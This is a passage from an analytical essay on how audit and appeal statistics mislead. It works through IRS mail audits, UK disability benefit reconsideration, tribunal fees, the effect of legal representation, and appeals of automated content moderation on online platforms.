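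What an audit model predicts affects which returns it selects. Suppose a low-income return has a 50 per cent chance of a $3,000 error, and a high-income return has a 30 per cent chance of a $40,000 error. A model that predicts whether there is an error selects the low-income return, while one that predicts the amount selects the high-income return, because its expected error is $12,000 rather than $1,500.

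Costs can reverse the choice again. If the low-income audit costs $50 by post and the high-income audit costs $5,000, the IRS recovers $30 per dollar spent on the first and $2.40 per dollar spent on the second. An agency maximising its return per dollar would choose the mail audit, even though the high-income audit would bring in $7,000 after costs and the mail audit only $1,450. Black and colleagues warn that a narrow focus on return on investment can make the distribution of audits across incomes less fair in this way.

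### When silence counts as a detected error

Mail audits may also look more productive than they are. The IRS records whether an audit changed the tax return, and from 2008 to 2016 around nine in ten mail audits of EITC returns did. An audit changes the return if the taxpayer never replies, so eligible people who don't respond raise this rate.

Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 people by post, and 500 of them are eligible for the credit they claimed. It disallows the 500 wrong claims, along with those of 300 eligible people who don't reply. The other 200 eligible people send adequate proof and keep their credit. The audits have changed 800 returns and so appear to be 80 per cent accurate, although only 500 claims were wrong. If the IRS then sends a more confusing letter and only 100 eligible people reply with adequate proof, the apparent accuracy rises to 90 per cent. With an average credit of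 $3,500, the IRS would also count the $1.4 million it withheld from 400 eligible people as revenue it had protected.

The same problem can make one group look less honest than another. Suppose half the claims in each of two groups are wrong, but 80 per cent of eligible people in the first group prove their claims and only 30 per cent in the second do. The audits will change 60 per cent of returns in the first group and 85 per cent in the second. A model trained on these results would send more letters to the second group.

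Judging audits by how rarely they leave a return unchanged already seems to affect whom the IRS selects. The working-paper version of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* found that a selection algorithm designed to minimise the share of audits with no change tends to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers. This does not show that taxpayers not replying is the cause, since such an algorithm would also favour returns with small but likely errors.

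It is not publicly known whether the IRS trains its models on cases where the taxpayer never responded. Guyton and colleagues had access to the exact variables used in selection but could not disclose them. They say the initial checks use a person's past filing history, so a claim disallowed because the person didn't respond could count against a later claim even if no model was trained on it. The IRS could instead train its models on its random audits, which depend much less on people answering a letter. But those audits, about 15,000 a year, had to cover all kinds of taxpayers, while mail audits produced hundreds of thousands of results on EITC claimants alone.

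## Compulsory internal review, deadlines and fees

Many people who object to a decision must ask the same institution to review it, meet a second deadline, or pay a fee before anyone independent will hear their case. Governments usually defend these steps as a cheap way to settle easy cases and discourage hopeless ones. But the steps may also lead people with little money, poor health or little help to give up even when their case is good.

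### How to test an added step

If a step discourages mainly weak cases, the success rate of the remaining appeals should rise. Suppose 100 people appeal. Fifty have strong cases, which win 80 per cent of the time, and 50 have weak ones, which win 20 per cent of the time, so the overall success rate is 50 per cent. A new form that deters 40 people with weak cases and nobody with a strong one raises the rate to 70 per cent. A form that deters half of each group leaves the rate at 50 per cent, even though 25 people with strong cases have given up.

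A flat success rate therefore suggests that a step doesn't sort cases by merit, but doesn't prove it, because an internal review also corrects some decisions. Suppose the reviewer decides 25 of the strong cases in the claimant's favour, and 25 people with weak cases accept the reviewer's explanation and stop. The tribunal then hears 25 strong and 25 weak cases, and the success rate is still 50 per cent, even though nobody with a strong case has given up.

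A rising success rate can also mislead. Suppose all 100 cases are equally good, but the 50 people with a representative win 70 per cent of the time and the 50 without one win 30 per cent. If the new step drives away 40 of the people without a representative, the success rate rises from 50 to 63 per cent, although the cases are no better than before. To find out whether the dropped cases were weaker, someone would have to re-decide a sample of them.

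### Reconsideration of a UK disability benefit

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. A private company assesses most claimants, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) then makes the decision. A claimant who disagrees must ask DWP for an internal review, called a "mandatory reconsideration", before appealing to an independent tribunal. The government introduced this requirement in 2013, the year PIP began, so there are no PIP appeals from before the requirement to use as a comparison.

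Benefits and Work's *The most vital fact you need to know about PIP appeals*, a guide for claimants, explains the time limits. A claimant has one month from the date on the decision letter to request a reconsideration. DWP may accept a late request for up to 13 months if it thinks the reason is good enough. DWP has no deadline for completing the reconsideration, but once it does, the claimant has another month to appeal.

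DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026) follows decisions from January 2021 to December 2025 through every stage and counts challenges up to March 2026. It separates initial decisions from award reviews, in which DWP looks again at the award of someone who already receives the benefit.

| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
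| Decisions for which claimants requested reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations followed by an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals that DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
| All decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

For every 1,000 initial decisions, claimants requested about 200 reconsiderations. If DWP completed them all, it changed about 32 awards and left 168 as they were. About 68 claimants appealed. DWP conceded 13 of those appeals, and the tribunal overturned about 30 decisions. Together, the two stages changed about 75 decisions, or slightly fewer if some people won an increase at reconsideration and a larger one on appeal. These figures are approximate because DWP rounds its percentages and some cases are still in progress.

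Most people who were refused PIP never asked for reconsideration. DWP awarded PIP in 54 per cent of initial decisions, so it refused 460 people in every 1,000. Even if all 200 requests for reconsideration came from people it refused, the other 260 never asked. Of the 168 people whose award did not change at reconsideration, at least 100 had not appealed by March 2026.

If those 100 people had all appealed, and had won at the same rate as people whose cases reached a hearing, the tribunal would have changed about 65 more decisions, nearly doubling the total. At half that rate, it would have changed about 33 more. We can't tell from the funnel which figure is closer to the truth.

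Because the percentages differ, it is also easy to choose a flattering or an alarming one. In November 2026 a peer asked the government what proportion of PIP assessments a tribunal had overturned, and the answer, in UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), was 3 per cent. That is correct as a share of initial decisions, but it counts everyone who received the benefit or never appealed as if a tribunal had approved the decision. It also leaves out the awards that DWP itself changed.

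Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026) claims that more than a quarter of PIP decisions "that are checked are wrong". It links to DWP's reconsideration figures, and DWP changed the award in 28 per cent of the reconsiderations it completed in the five years to April 2026. But claimants chose which decisions to challenge, so the figure is not an error rate for PIP decisions. It is higher than the 16 per cent in the table because it includes award reviews and refusals DWP made before any assessment.

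### Has the step removed weak cases?

Older figures allow a rough version of the test. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, 780,000 PIP awards stayed the same after reconsideration between April 2013 and September 2020. Claimants appealed in 46 per cent of these cases and won 67 per cent of hearings. For decisions since 2021, at most about 40 per cent of such claimants appealed, and they won 65 per cent of hearings.

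More people now seem to stop after reconsideration, but those who continue are no more likely to win. If most of the additional people who stopped had weak cases, the success rate should have risen.

One possible explanation is that DWP now concedes more of the strong cases before a hearing. It conceded 13 per cent of appeals in the earlier period and 19 per cent in the later one. But counting these concessions as successes makes little difference. If all the other appeals had reached a hearing, claimants would have succeeded in about 71 per cent of appeals in the earlier period and 72 per cent in the later one.

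The comparison has two other weaknesses. Some recent claimants may still appeal, which would narrow the gap in appeal rates. DWP may also have made better initial decisions, in which case the success rate could have stayed steady even if people with weaker cases were somewhat more likely to drop out.

Award reviews support the same conclusion. At reconsideration, DWP changed a larger share of award review decisions than of initial decisions. It then conceded almost half of the appeals and still lost four in five hearings. These two rounds of correction did not leave the tribunal with mainly weak cases, perhaps because people who already receive PIP have qualified before and so have stronger cases when DWP cuts their award.

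*The cost of not getting Personal Independence Payment decisions right first time* (Latimer, Shah and colleagues, 2021) counted about 780,000 claims in 2019/20. DWP changed 92,200 awards at reconsideration and claimants won 59,400 appeals, so Latimer and colleagues concluded that one claimant in five had the original decision changed.

These figures do not show that corrections have since fallen from 20 per cent of decisions to 7.5 per cent. The 2019/20 count of 315,483 reconsiderations would mean that claimants challenged 40 per cent of that year's decisions, whereas JUSTICE gives 23 per cent for the whole period from 2013 to September 2020. The 2019/20 count probably includes challenges to award reviews or to decisions from earlier years. It may also count twice anyone whose award changed at both stages.

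### Why claimants stop

*Personal Independence Payment Claimant Research* (Barry, Blake and colleagues, 2018) reports on three rounds of surveys and interviews with PIP claimants, which the research company Ipsos MORI carried out for DWP in 2016 and 2017. According to Disability Rights UK, among people who did not appeal after an unsuccessful reconsideration, 37 per cent said the process would be too stressful, 20 per cent did not expect the award to change and 20 per cent were too unwell. In longer interviews, some people said they could not get help with an appeal or feared that the anxiety would make their condition worse.

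Only one of these reasons, expecting no change, might reflect a weak case, and even the people who gave it may have been wrong. Someone who has just lost a reconsideration could easily assume that the tribunal would reach the same decision, although claimants win about two-thirds of hearings.

Losing appeals to illness is a particular problem for a disability benefit. A person with severe depression may qualify for PIP because she struggles to deal with other people and make decisions, and the same difficulties may stop her from appealing. Her dropping out would then suggest that her case was strong. In the US disability survey described earlier, people who said their health prevented them from working were more likely to appeal, so illness does not always have this effect. But that survey covered all rejected applicants, while Ipsos MORI asked individual people why they had stopped.

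People may also drop out before DWP records a request. *Mandatory Reconsideration in 2024* (2024), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), describes "explanation calls" in which a DWP official telephones someone who has asked for a reconsideration. The official generally repeats the reasons for the decision and asks whether the claimant is now happy to accept it. If she agrees, DWP does not register her request. She usually receives nothing in writing, the official does not tell her about her appeal rights, and she cannot go directly to the tribunal. Wherever DWP makes these calls, its statistics will miss some of the people who tried to object.

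Someone with a partial award has another reason to hesitate, because a reviewer can lower the award as well as raise it. CPAG advises claimants to check the risks before challenging a PIP decision. A claimant who receives the lower rate but is entitled to the higher one may decide to keep what she has. DWP will then underpay her for as long as the award lasts, though she won't be counted among the people it refused.

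Missed deadlines cause some wrong refusals before any appeal. During part of 2021, DWP gave claimants longer to return the form that describes how their disability affects them. When it resumed automatic refusals for people who missed the deadline, more of them requested a reconsideration, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award jumped in July. DWP evidently reversed many of these refusals once people objected. Those who did not object would have remained refused, much like the taxpayers who never answered the IRS.

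### Cost, speed and early correction

Latimer and colleagues estimate that in 2019/20 each reconsideration cost DWP £66 to £92 and each appeal £285 to £399. At the middle of each range, 200 reconsiderations cost £15,800, about as much as 46 appeals. Reconsideration therefore saves DWP money if it prevents more than about 46 appeals for every 200 requests.

Correcting mistakes early would not prevent that many appeals. In the recent figures, DWP changed the award in only about 16% of requests, and not all of those claimants would have appealed. The rest of the reduction has to come from people who give up after losing the reconsideration.

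Reconsideration compares better if the calculation includes the tribunal's costs, which Latimer and colleagues left out. If an appeal costs DWP and the tribunal together more than about £500, avoiding 32 appeals would pay for all 200 reconsiderations. An appeal that needs a hearing seems likely to cost more than that. The government as a whole could therefore save money through early correction alone, even if DWP did not.

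The step can also save claimants time. Latimer and colleagues put the average wait at 7 weeks for a reconsideration and a further 31 weeks for an appeal. Someone who wins at reconsideration therefore receives the money 24 weeks earlier than if she had gone straight to the tribunal, while someone who has to appeal anyway waits 7 weeks longer. With 32 people winning at reconsideration and 68 having to appeal, the step saves 768 weeks of waiting in total and adds 476.

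That balance depends on how quickly DWP works. Assuming the same 31-week wait for an appeal, the time savings disappear once a reconsideration takes longer than about ten weeks. Benefits and Work reported an average of 75 days in July 2025, slightly over that point. DWP reported a median of 43 days for new claims in April 2026, well under it. None of this helps the largest group, the people who stop before appealing.

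DWP can also correct more mistakes at reconsideration if it looks for the missing evidence. In 2019 it began contacting claimants for more information, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. Other changes that year may have contributed, but the rise suggests that many earlier reconsiderations had upheld a refusal because DWP hadn't asked the claimant for the information it needed. The share fell again between mid-2021 and mid-2022.

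These are good arguments for an internal review, but not for making the claimant ask twice. JUSTICE proposes abolishing mandatory reconsideration as a separate stage. Claimants would appeal directly to the tribunal, and DWP would then have to review the decision without the claimant doing anything more. DWP could still telephone for evidence and change the award within weeks. If it did not change the award, the case would go to a hearing unless the claimant withdrew it. The proposal would probably cost more, because more cases would reach the tribunal and some would be weak, but the tribunal would also hear from people who now stop between the two stages.

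### Income during the wait, and Scotland's approach

Waiting is harder for claimants who have to go without the disputed money. When DWP reduces or ends an existing PIP award, it generally stops paying the difference while the claimant challenges the decision. Latimer and colleagues describe a man with nerve damage who had exchanged the mobility part of his PIP for a car. He had to return the car after a reassessment and then struggled to leave the house while he waited for his appeal.

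The High Court considered this problem in R (Connor) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (2020). The case concerned Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work. DWP paid it to eligible claimants while they waited for a tribunal, but not while they waited for the compulsory reconsideration that came first. According to JUSTICE's summary, the court ruled that requiring these claimants to go through reconsideration first unjustifiably impeded their right of access to a court, because there was no good reason to withhold the payments during that stage.

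The ruling has had a narrow effect. According to JUSTICE, Employment and Support Allowance was the only benefit that continued during an appeal, and the government was already replacing it with Universal Credit. PIP did not continue during an appeal, so PIP claimants still have to request a reconsideration first.

Scotland has replaced PIP with Adult Disability Payment, run by its own agency, Social Security Scotland. A claimant who disagrees with a decision asks for a redetermination, in which an official decides the claim afresh instead of checking whether the first decision was reasonable. The agency has 56 days to do this, and if it misses the deadline, the claimant can go to the tribunal without waiting for the redetermination. A claimant whose existing award has been cut can also receive Short-Term Assistance, which keeps payments at the earlier level during the challenge.

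These rules remove two reasons for giving up, the open-ended wait and the loss of income. But claimants still have to act twice, once for the redetermination and again for the appeal. Comparing how many Scottish and English claimants stop between the two stages would help show how much the wait and the lost income matter, though the two benefits also differ in how officials assess people.

In England and Wales, reform has concentrated on the original decisions. The Timms Review, a government-commissioned review of PIP, published its final report on 24 November 2026. FE News' *Government accepts fast track and fewer PIP reviews* reports that ministers immediately accepted two recommendations: a fast track for people with severe, well-documented conditions, and fewer award reviews for people who are unlikely to improve. The second change should prevent some errors, because when DWP does not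 review an award, there is no new decision to challenge.

More claimants may need to challenge decisions in the meantime. DWP granted 46.4 per cent of new claims in July 2024 but only 35.8 per cent in July 2026, according to LBC's *PIP claims balloon to record high* (2026). Weaker claims or stricter decisions could explain the lower rate. If more claimants also give up before appealing, the number of appeals might hardly change.

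### Internal review in place of an appeal

The UK's Immigration Act 2014 went further than mandatory reconsideration. It replaced the right to appeal to a tribunal with an administrative review by the Home Office for many immigration decisions, including refusals to extend work and study visas. The right to appeal remained mainly for refused asylum and human rights claims.

Before the change, about half of appeals in work and study cases succeeded. Early in the new system, fewer than one in ten administrative reviews of decisions made inside the UK succeeded. If the reform had only discouraged hopeless challenges, the success rate should have risen.

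A fall this large can't come only from a change in who applied. A Home Office official, instead of a judge, now reviewed the decision, looked only for certain kinds of mistake, and would not usually consider new evidence. An applicant who had forgotten to include a bank statement might have won at the tribunal by producing it, but would lose at administrative review. The earlier rate therefore overstated how often the Home Office had misjudged the documents it had, as with the incomplete requests to Medicare Advantage insurers. The later rate probably understated it, since the department was checking its own work. The fall therefore doesn't show that the original decisions became more accurate.

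### Fees

In July 2013, the UK government began charging people to bring claims against their employers in an employment tribunal. Bringing a claim had previously been free. A simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, cost £390 if it went to a hearing, and a claim for unfair dismissal or discrimination cost £1,200. People with low incomes and few savings could apply for a reduction.

Employment tribunal claims are first claims against an employer, not appeals against an official decision, but they provide a clearer test because a fee does not itself correct any mistakes. The Supreme Court considered the effect of the fees in R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor (2017), a case brought by a trade union. Claims had fallen by 66 to 70 per cent and had not recovered. The proportion that succeeded had also fallen since the fees began, so the lost claims were evidently not mainly weak ones.

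Even this evidence needs some care because, from 2014, people had to contact a conciliation service before bringing a claim. Employers may have used that stage to settle the strongest cases, which would have lowered the success rate among the rest. But conciliation can't explain the sharp fall in claims, which came before it began.

The court ruled that the fees were unlawful because they prevented access to justice. It said a fee can do this even to someone who can afford it, if the claim is worth too little to justify paying. Suppose a worker has a 70 per cent chance of winning £500 in unpaid wages, and gets her £390 fee back if the employer pays. If half of losing employers never pay, she has a 35 per cent chance of gaining £500 and a 65 per cent chance of losing £390, which is an average loss of about £79.

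Suppose someone else has only a 25 per cent chance of winning £10,000, with a fee of £1,200 and the same risk that the employer won't pay. That person would gain about £200 on average, so it makes sense to go ahead. The fee has stopped the stronger claim but not the weaker one, because the weaker one is worth more.

A fee is even less useful for separating strong cases from weak ones when a great deal is at stake. In the United States, the budget act of July 2025 raised the fee for appealing an immigration judge's decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals from $110 to at least $900. Many of these appeals concern deportation. If staying in the country is worth $50,000 to someone, even a 5 per cent chance of success is worth $2,500, so a person with a very weak case still has reason to pay. The fee is most likely to deter people who can't raise $900, however strong their cases are.

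## Legal representation and who wins

Someone who can't raise $900 for an immigration appeal probably can't hire a lawyer to argue it. People with a lawyer or other representative often win more of their cases than people without one. *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2023) cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that judges were about three times as likely to approve a disability claim at a hearing when the claimant had a representative. But this gap doesn't show how much the representatives helped, because claimants with strong cases may find it easier to get representation.

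Lawyers can appear to improve appellants' chances simply by accepting stronger cases. Suppose that, with or without a lawyer, appellants with strong cases win 70 per cent of the time and those with weak cases win 20 per cent. If there are 100 of each, and lawyers accept 80 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones, their clients win 60 appeals out of 100 and everyone else wins 30 out of 100, although the lawyers have changed no result. Appellants who find a lawyer in time may also be better organised, have clearer records or know someone who has been through the process. The same problem affects comparisons between property owners who hire an agent to appeal their assessment and those who don't.

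Selection can also make representatives look less useful than they are. In US disability claims, a representative normally receives a quarter of the claimant's back pay, up to $6,000, and nothing if the claim fails. Suppose a claim would earn a $4,000 fee and the work costs the representative $1,500. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the claim is worth $2,400 and the representative will take it. If the chance is 30 per cent, it is worth only $1,200 and the representative will turn it down. But the surest claims may pay nothing, because back pay starts only after a five-month waiting period. A dying claimant who succeeds within three months of the onset of illness has no back pay to share. Hoynes and colleagues found that only 5.8 per cent of applicants flagged as terminally ill had a representative from a law firm when they first applied, compared with 16.8 per cent of those with back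 problems, which rarely qualify automatically.

Offering lawyers to applicants by lottery solves the problem, because strong and weak cases should then be equally common among those who receive an offer and those who don't. Without a lottery, researchers can look for an instrument, meaning something that affects who gets a lawyer but has no other connection with the result.

### Law firms in search of new clients

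State examiners decide disability insurance applications for the Social Security Administration. Applicants they refuse can appeal to a hearing before an administrative law judge, though in most states they must first go through an internal review. Representatives have long been common at hearings, where 82 per cent of claimants had one between 2007 and 2014. They used to be rare at the first application, but the share of applicants with a representative from a law firm rose from 8 per cent in 2010 to 15 per cent in 2014.

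Hoynes and colleagues link this rise to stricter hearings. Between 2008 and 2017, the share of claims that succeeded at a hearing or a later stage fell from 79 to 55 per cent, which cost the firms a lot of money. Some appear to have looked for new business among first-time applicants. Applicants were more likely to have a representative from the start in areas where firms handled many hearings, because those firms had more income to replace.

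The instrument is the share of hearings in the applicant's area that law firms handled in the month before she applied. To see how it works, imagine two areas with similar applicants. In the first, 10 per cent have a representative and examiners approve 32 per cent of applications. In the second, where the firms are more active, 20 per cent have a representative and examiners approve 34.3 per cent. If nothing else differs, 10 more representatives per 100 applicants have produced 2.3 more awards:

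effect of representation = difference in awards / difference in representation = 2.3 / 10 = 23 percentage points

This method works only if the firms' market share affects awards through representation alone. Hoynes and colleagues give several reasons to think so. They calculated the share from other people's cases, which judges had already decided, and the examiners who handle first applications work separately from those judges. They also compared applicants with similar ages, education and diagnoses, and allowed for differences between examiners' offices and between months. These steps can't rule out every other explanation. If firms expanded where doctors were also starting to keep better records, some of the effect of better records would be wrongly credited to representatives.

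The table compares the two methods, using 7.4 million applications from 2010 to 2014. The ordinary comparison also adjusts for applicants' recorded characteristics. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, which readers can calculate from the published standard errors.

| Effect of having a representative from the start | Ordinary comparison | Estimate using the instrument | Range |
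|---|---|---|---|
| Award at first decision | +0.7 points | +23 points | 0 to +46 |
| Appeal to a hearing | +27 points | −45 points | −81 to −10 |
| Award in the end, including on appeal | +5 points | −14 points | −46 to +17 |
| Total time to a final decision | +17 days | −316 days | −613 to −20 |

The ordinary comparison suggests that representatives hardly help at the first decision and encourage their clients to appeal. The instrumental-variable estimates in the third column suggest that they win many claims early and greatly reduce appeals. Only these estimates are causal, and they are imprecise. Using two other versions of the instrument, Hoynes and colleagues estimated that representation increased first awards by 14 and 17 percentage points, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The estimated fall in appeals was more stable, at about 40 points with both versions. In an earlier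 version of the paper, Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2020, revised 2021) had estimated a fall of 60 points.

Hoynes and colleagues conclude that early representation has no detectable effect on final awards, and that representatives mainly help claimants win earlier the awards they would otherwise have won on appeal. But the range in the table includes both a substantial rise and a large fall in final awards.

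The estimates also apply only to applicants whose use of a representative depended on how active the firms were locally. These applicants made up about 10 per cent of the total and were better off than most. Only 32 per cent of them had also applied for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled people with very low incomes and few assets, compared with 53 per cent of all applicants. The results may not hold for the poorest applicants, who are the least likely to find help elsewhere.

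### Fewer appeals without better decisions

Appeals can fall because the agency refuses fewer people, or because the people it refuses give up. Hoynes and colleagues' estimates suggest that early representation does both. For every 1,000 marginal applicants, it would raise the number of awards at the first decision from about 145 to about 377, a drop of 232 in refusals, and would reduce appeals by 453. At most 232 of those missing appeals can come from the people who receive awards instead of refusals, so at least 221 must come from people the agency still refuses.

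Hoynes and colleagues suggest that a representative who loses the first decision takes it as a sign that the case is weak and doesn't want to spend more on it. Advice not to appeal can spare a claimant with no real chance a wait of about two years, during which any substantial work would weaken her claim. But it may also end a case that a judge would have approved.

The effect of representation seems to depend on the claimant's condition. For people with mental health conditions, representation raised awards at the first decision by an estimated 79 points, and appeals almost disappeared. For people with muscle, bone or joint problems other than back pain, it had little effect on first awards but reduced final awards by an estimated 29 points. Hoynes and colleagues conclude that these applicants would do better without a representative at the first stage, because having one tends to make an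 appeal less likely. The estimates for these smaller groups are even less precise than the overall ones, but they suggest that the same fall in appeals could reflect earlier awards for one group and abandoned claims for another.

An agency that watched only its appeals might credit the fall to a new training course for examiners, even if they were judging claims exactly as before. It could learn more from why representatives succeed. About 20 of the 23 points came from awards for conditions on the Listing of Impairments, a long, technical list of conditions that qualify automatically. Representatives seem to be good at showing that a client's condition is on the list. If so, some people without a representative are refused despite having a listed condition, and the agency could change its form or its examiners' checks to find them.

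### Lawyers in immigration courts

In US immigration courts, a government lawyer always argues for deportation, but the government generally doesn't have to pay for the immigrant's lawyer. *A National Study of Access to Counsel in Immigration Court* (Eagly and Shafer, 2015) examined more than 1.2 million deportation cases decided between 2007 and 2012. Only 37 per cent of the immigrants had a lawyer at any point before the decision. Among otherwise similar cases, the odds of obtaining relief from deportation, such as asylum, were five and a half times as high for people with a lawyer. For example, if 10 per cent of people without lawyers obtained relief, about 38 per cent of similar people with lawyers would.

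Much of this difference may arise because people without lawyers are less likely to ask for relief. The odds of seeking it were fifteen times as high for people with a lawyer. Someone who fears persecution but doesn't know that she must apply for asylum will lose without the judge considering her reasons for staying. A lawyer could prevent that, but lawyers are also more likely to accept clients who have grounds for asylum. Court records include a person's nationality and whether the government detained them, but not how strong their asylum claim was before a lawyer saw it.

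*Access to Counsel in Immigration Court, Revisited* (Eagly, Shafer and Moulton, 2025) extended the study to almost 2.9 million cases from 2013 to 2024. About 64 per cent of immigrants with lawyers avoided deportation, and they were 4.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. Eagly and colleagues state that they don't claim representation caused these results, since lawyers may choose stronger cases and people with such cases may try harder to find a lawyer. They also cite research by Banks Miller, Linda Camp Keith and Jennifer Holmes, who found that having no lawyer was better than having a poor one.

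Detention makes it much harder to get a lawyer. In the earlier period, 14 per cent of detained people had one, compared with 65 per cent of those the government had detained and then released, and 71 per cent of those it never detained. Part of the gap between the detained and the released may exist because people with lawyers were more likely to obtain release. From 2013 to 2024, 69 per cent of detained people still had no lawyer. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Immigration Courts* reports Eagly and Shafer's finding that, among detained people in the earlier period, those with representation were 10.5 times as likely to succeed as those without. This ratio isn't a causal estimate either, because when lawyers are so scarce, they can be especially selective about which detained clients they take.

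The New York Immigrant Family Unity Project, which began in 2013 with money from the city and private donors, was the first programme in the country to provide lawyers to detained immigrants without choosing the strongest cases. Eagly and colleagues cite a study that credits it with raising representation rates, but that does not by itself show that more people won. The fairest test is to compare the outcomes of all the detained people the programme covers, including those who turn down a lawyer, with those of similar people from before it began or from courts it doesn't cover. Even then, a change in whom the government detains could alter the results.

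In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the latest with figures, 47 per cent of people whose cases judges decided had a lawyer, compared with 31 per cent of those still waiting. Some who are waiting may find a lawyer before their hearing, but lawyers are already stretched. There were 16,976 representatives handling more than 1.4 million cases, or about 84 each, while almost 2.9 million people had no representative.

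The representation rate for decided cases can be misleading. It reached 79 per cent in 2021, when the pandemic closed most courtrooms and judges decided only about 100,000 cases. People with lawyers were more likely to get one of the few hearings. By 2024 judges were deciding more than 660,000 cases a year, so some of the later fall in the rate reflects a change in which cases they decided. The government's old method of counting court proceedings instead of people also overstated access to lawyers. If a woman with a lawyer has three proceedings and a man without one has one proceeding, lawyers appear in 75 per cent of the proceedings but represent only half the people.

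All these figures predate the second Trump administration, which in 2025 tried to stop funding lawyers for unaccompanied children and for people unable to represent themselves. Legal challenges to these cuts had succeeded when Eagly and colleagues wrote. The administration also signed agreements with large law firms to direct their free legal work to causes it preferred. Eagly and colleagues expect the shortage of lawyers to grow. The effect of these policies is harder to follow because the Justice Department stopped including representation in its annual statistics after 2016 and now publishes only brief snapshots.

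### A lottery for unemployment appeals

In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) studied 207 people in Massachusetts who had unemployment benefit appeals and asked for help from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent clients. The Bureau offered to represent a random selection of them. According to J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, the offer did not increase people's chances of winning, and it made the process longer.

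Because the offer was made at random, the result can't be explained by systematically weaker cases in the offered group, as it could be if lawyers had chosen their clients. But the trial tested the offer of a representative, and the effect of having one could be larger, because some people may have turned the offer down and others who received no offer may have found help elsewhere. If 90 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second had a representative, the offer would have raised representation by 50 percentage points. If having a representative increased the chance of winning by 20 points, the groups' success rates would then differ by only 10 points.

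A trial of 207 people could easily miss a difference of that size. With groups of equal size and a win rate of about 70 per cent, researchers could not distinguish a gap smaller than roughly 12 percentage points from chance. The result is strong evidence against a very large effect of the offer, but only weak evidence that representatives made no difference.

Researchers can use the lottery as an instrument and divide the 10-point difference in wins by the 50-point difference in representation, which recovers the 20-point effect. This assumes that the offer changed results only by changing who had a representative. Comparing everyone who had a representative with everyone who didn't would bring back the selection the lottery removed, because people who accept an offer may be more worried about their case, and people who find help elsewhere may be more determined.

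The people in the trial may also have needed less help than most. Greiner and Pattanayak assigned offers only among claimants who had phoned the student organisation, so everyone had already recognised the problem and sought help. Someone who can do that might also be able to explain to a judge why she lost her job. An immigrant facing deportation has to apply much more complicated law, possibly in a language she doesn't speak and from a detention centre. The experiment therefore doesn't show that lawyers are of little use in immigration cases.

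At least one experiment has found a larger benefit. Hoynes and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Carroll Seron and others (2001) in New York City's housing court, in which poor tenants did better with lawyers. The value of a representative probably depends on the type of case, the quality of the help and how much the judge does to draw out the facts.

The added delay in Massachusetts is hard on people without wages, although a representative may have needed the time to prepare. In disability claims, early representation appears to have saved almost a year, mainly by making a hearing unnecessary. A representative who joins after the claim is refused can't save that time.

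### What an overturned decision records

Overturning a decision requires both an error and someone able to prove it, so the number of overturned decisions depends partly on the supply of lawyers.

Suppose an office wrongly refuses 200 people a year, and half of them have a lawyer. Of those with lawyers, 60 per cent appeal and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, which gives 48 overturned decisions. Of those without, 20 per cent appeal and half of those appeals succeed, which gives 10. The next year a legal aid programme closes and only 20 of the 200 have a lawyer. At the same rates, the number of overturned decisions falls from 58 to about 28. The office has made as many errors as before, but anyone who judged it by overturned decisions would conclude that its errors had halved.

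If the institution recorded whether each appellant had a representative, it would see that the share with one had changed and could avoid mistaking the fall for an improvement. But it couldn't simply use the results of people with lawyers to estimate how many others it had wrongly refused, since lawyers may have chosen the stronger cases.

Reviewers may also see different types of error. David Hausman, whose research Eagly and colleagues cite, found that people without lawyers brought only 5.9 per cent of appeals to the Board of Immigration Appeals. Some appellants may have hired a lawyer only after losing, so the Board probably sees more cases that began without one than this figure suggests. Even so, if judges often fail to tell people without lawyers that they can apply for asylum, the Board may see few of those mistakes, and it will see many more disputes over points lawyers thought worth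 arguing.

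## Appeals on online platforms, where filing is nearly free

When Facebook removes a post, the user can ask for a second review in the app, without a fee or a lawyer. Yet people contest fewer than one in ten of Facebook's content removals, and about one in 200 of the automated copyright claims on YouTube. If cost were the main reason wronged people don't appeal, almost all of them should appeal here, and platforms could treat appeals as a fair record of their errors. The low rates don't settle whether free appeals remove the selection effect, because many of the people who don't appeal may know that they broke the rules.

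### From a software flag to an outside body

Facebook's owner, Meta, uses software that matches new posts against ones it has already removed, and AI models that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Depending on the result, the software leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), 81 per cent of content removals in the EU in the first half of 2025 were automated. A user whose post is removed can ask Meta for another review.

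Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and a platform can't decide a complaint by automated means alone. The right to complain covers removals, account suspensions and limits on a post's reach or earnings. It also extends to people who reported content that the platform then left up, including some victims who would struggle to get a hearing in court.

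Article 21 lets both groups take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body charges users little or nothing. Its decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Czech photographer's artistic nude that Meta had removed from Facebook, even though both nipples were blurred and the photo therefore complied with Meta's rules. The Appeals Centre, a certified body, received the dispute in December 2025 and recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

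### Why the platforms' rates can't be ranked

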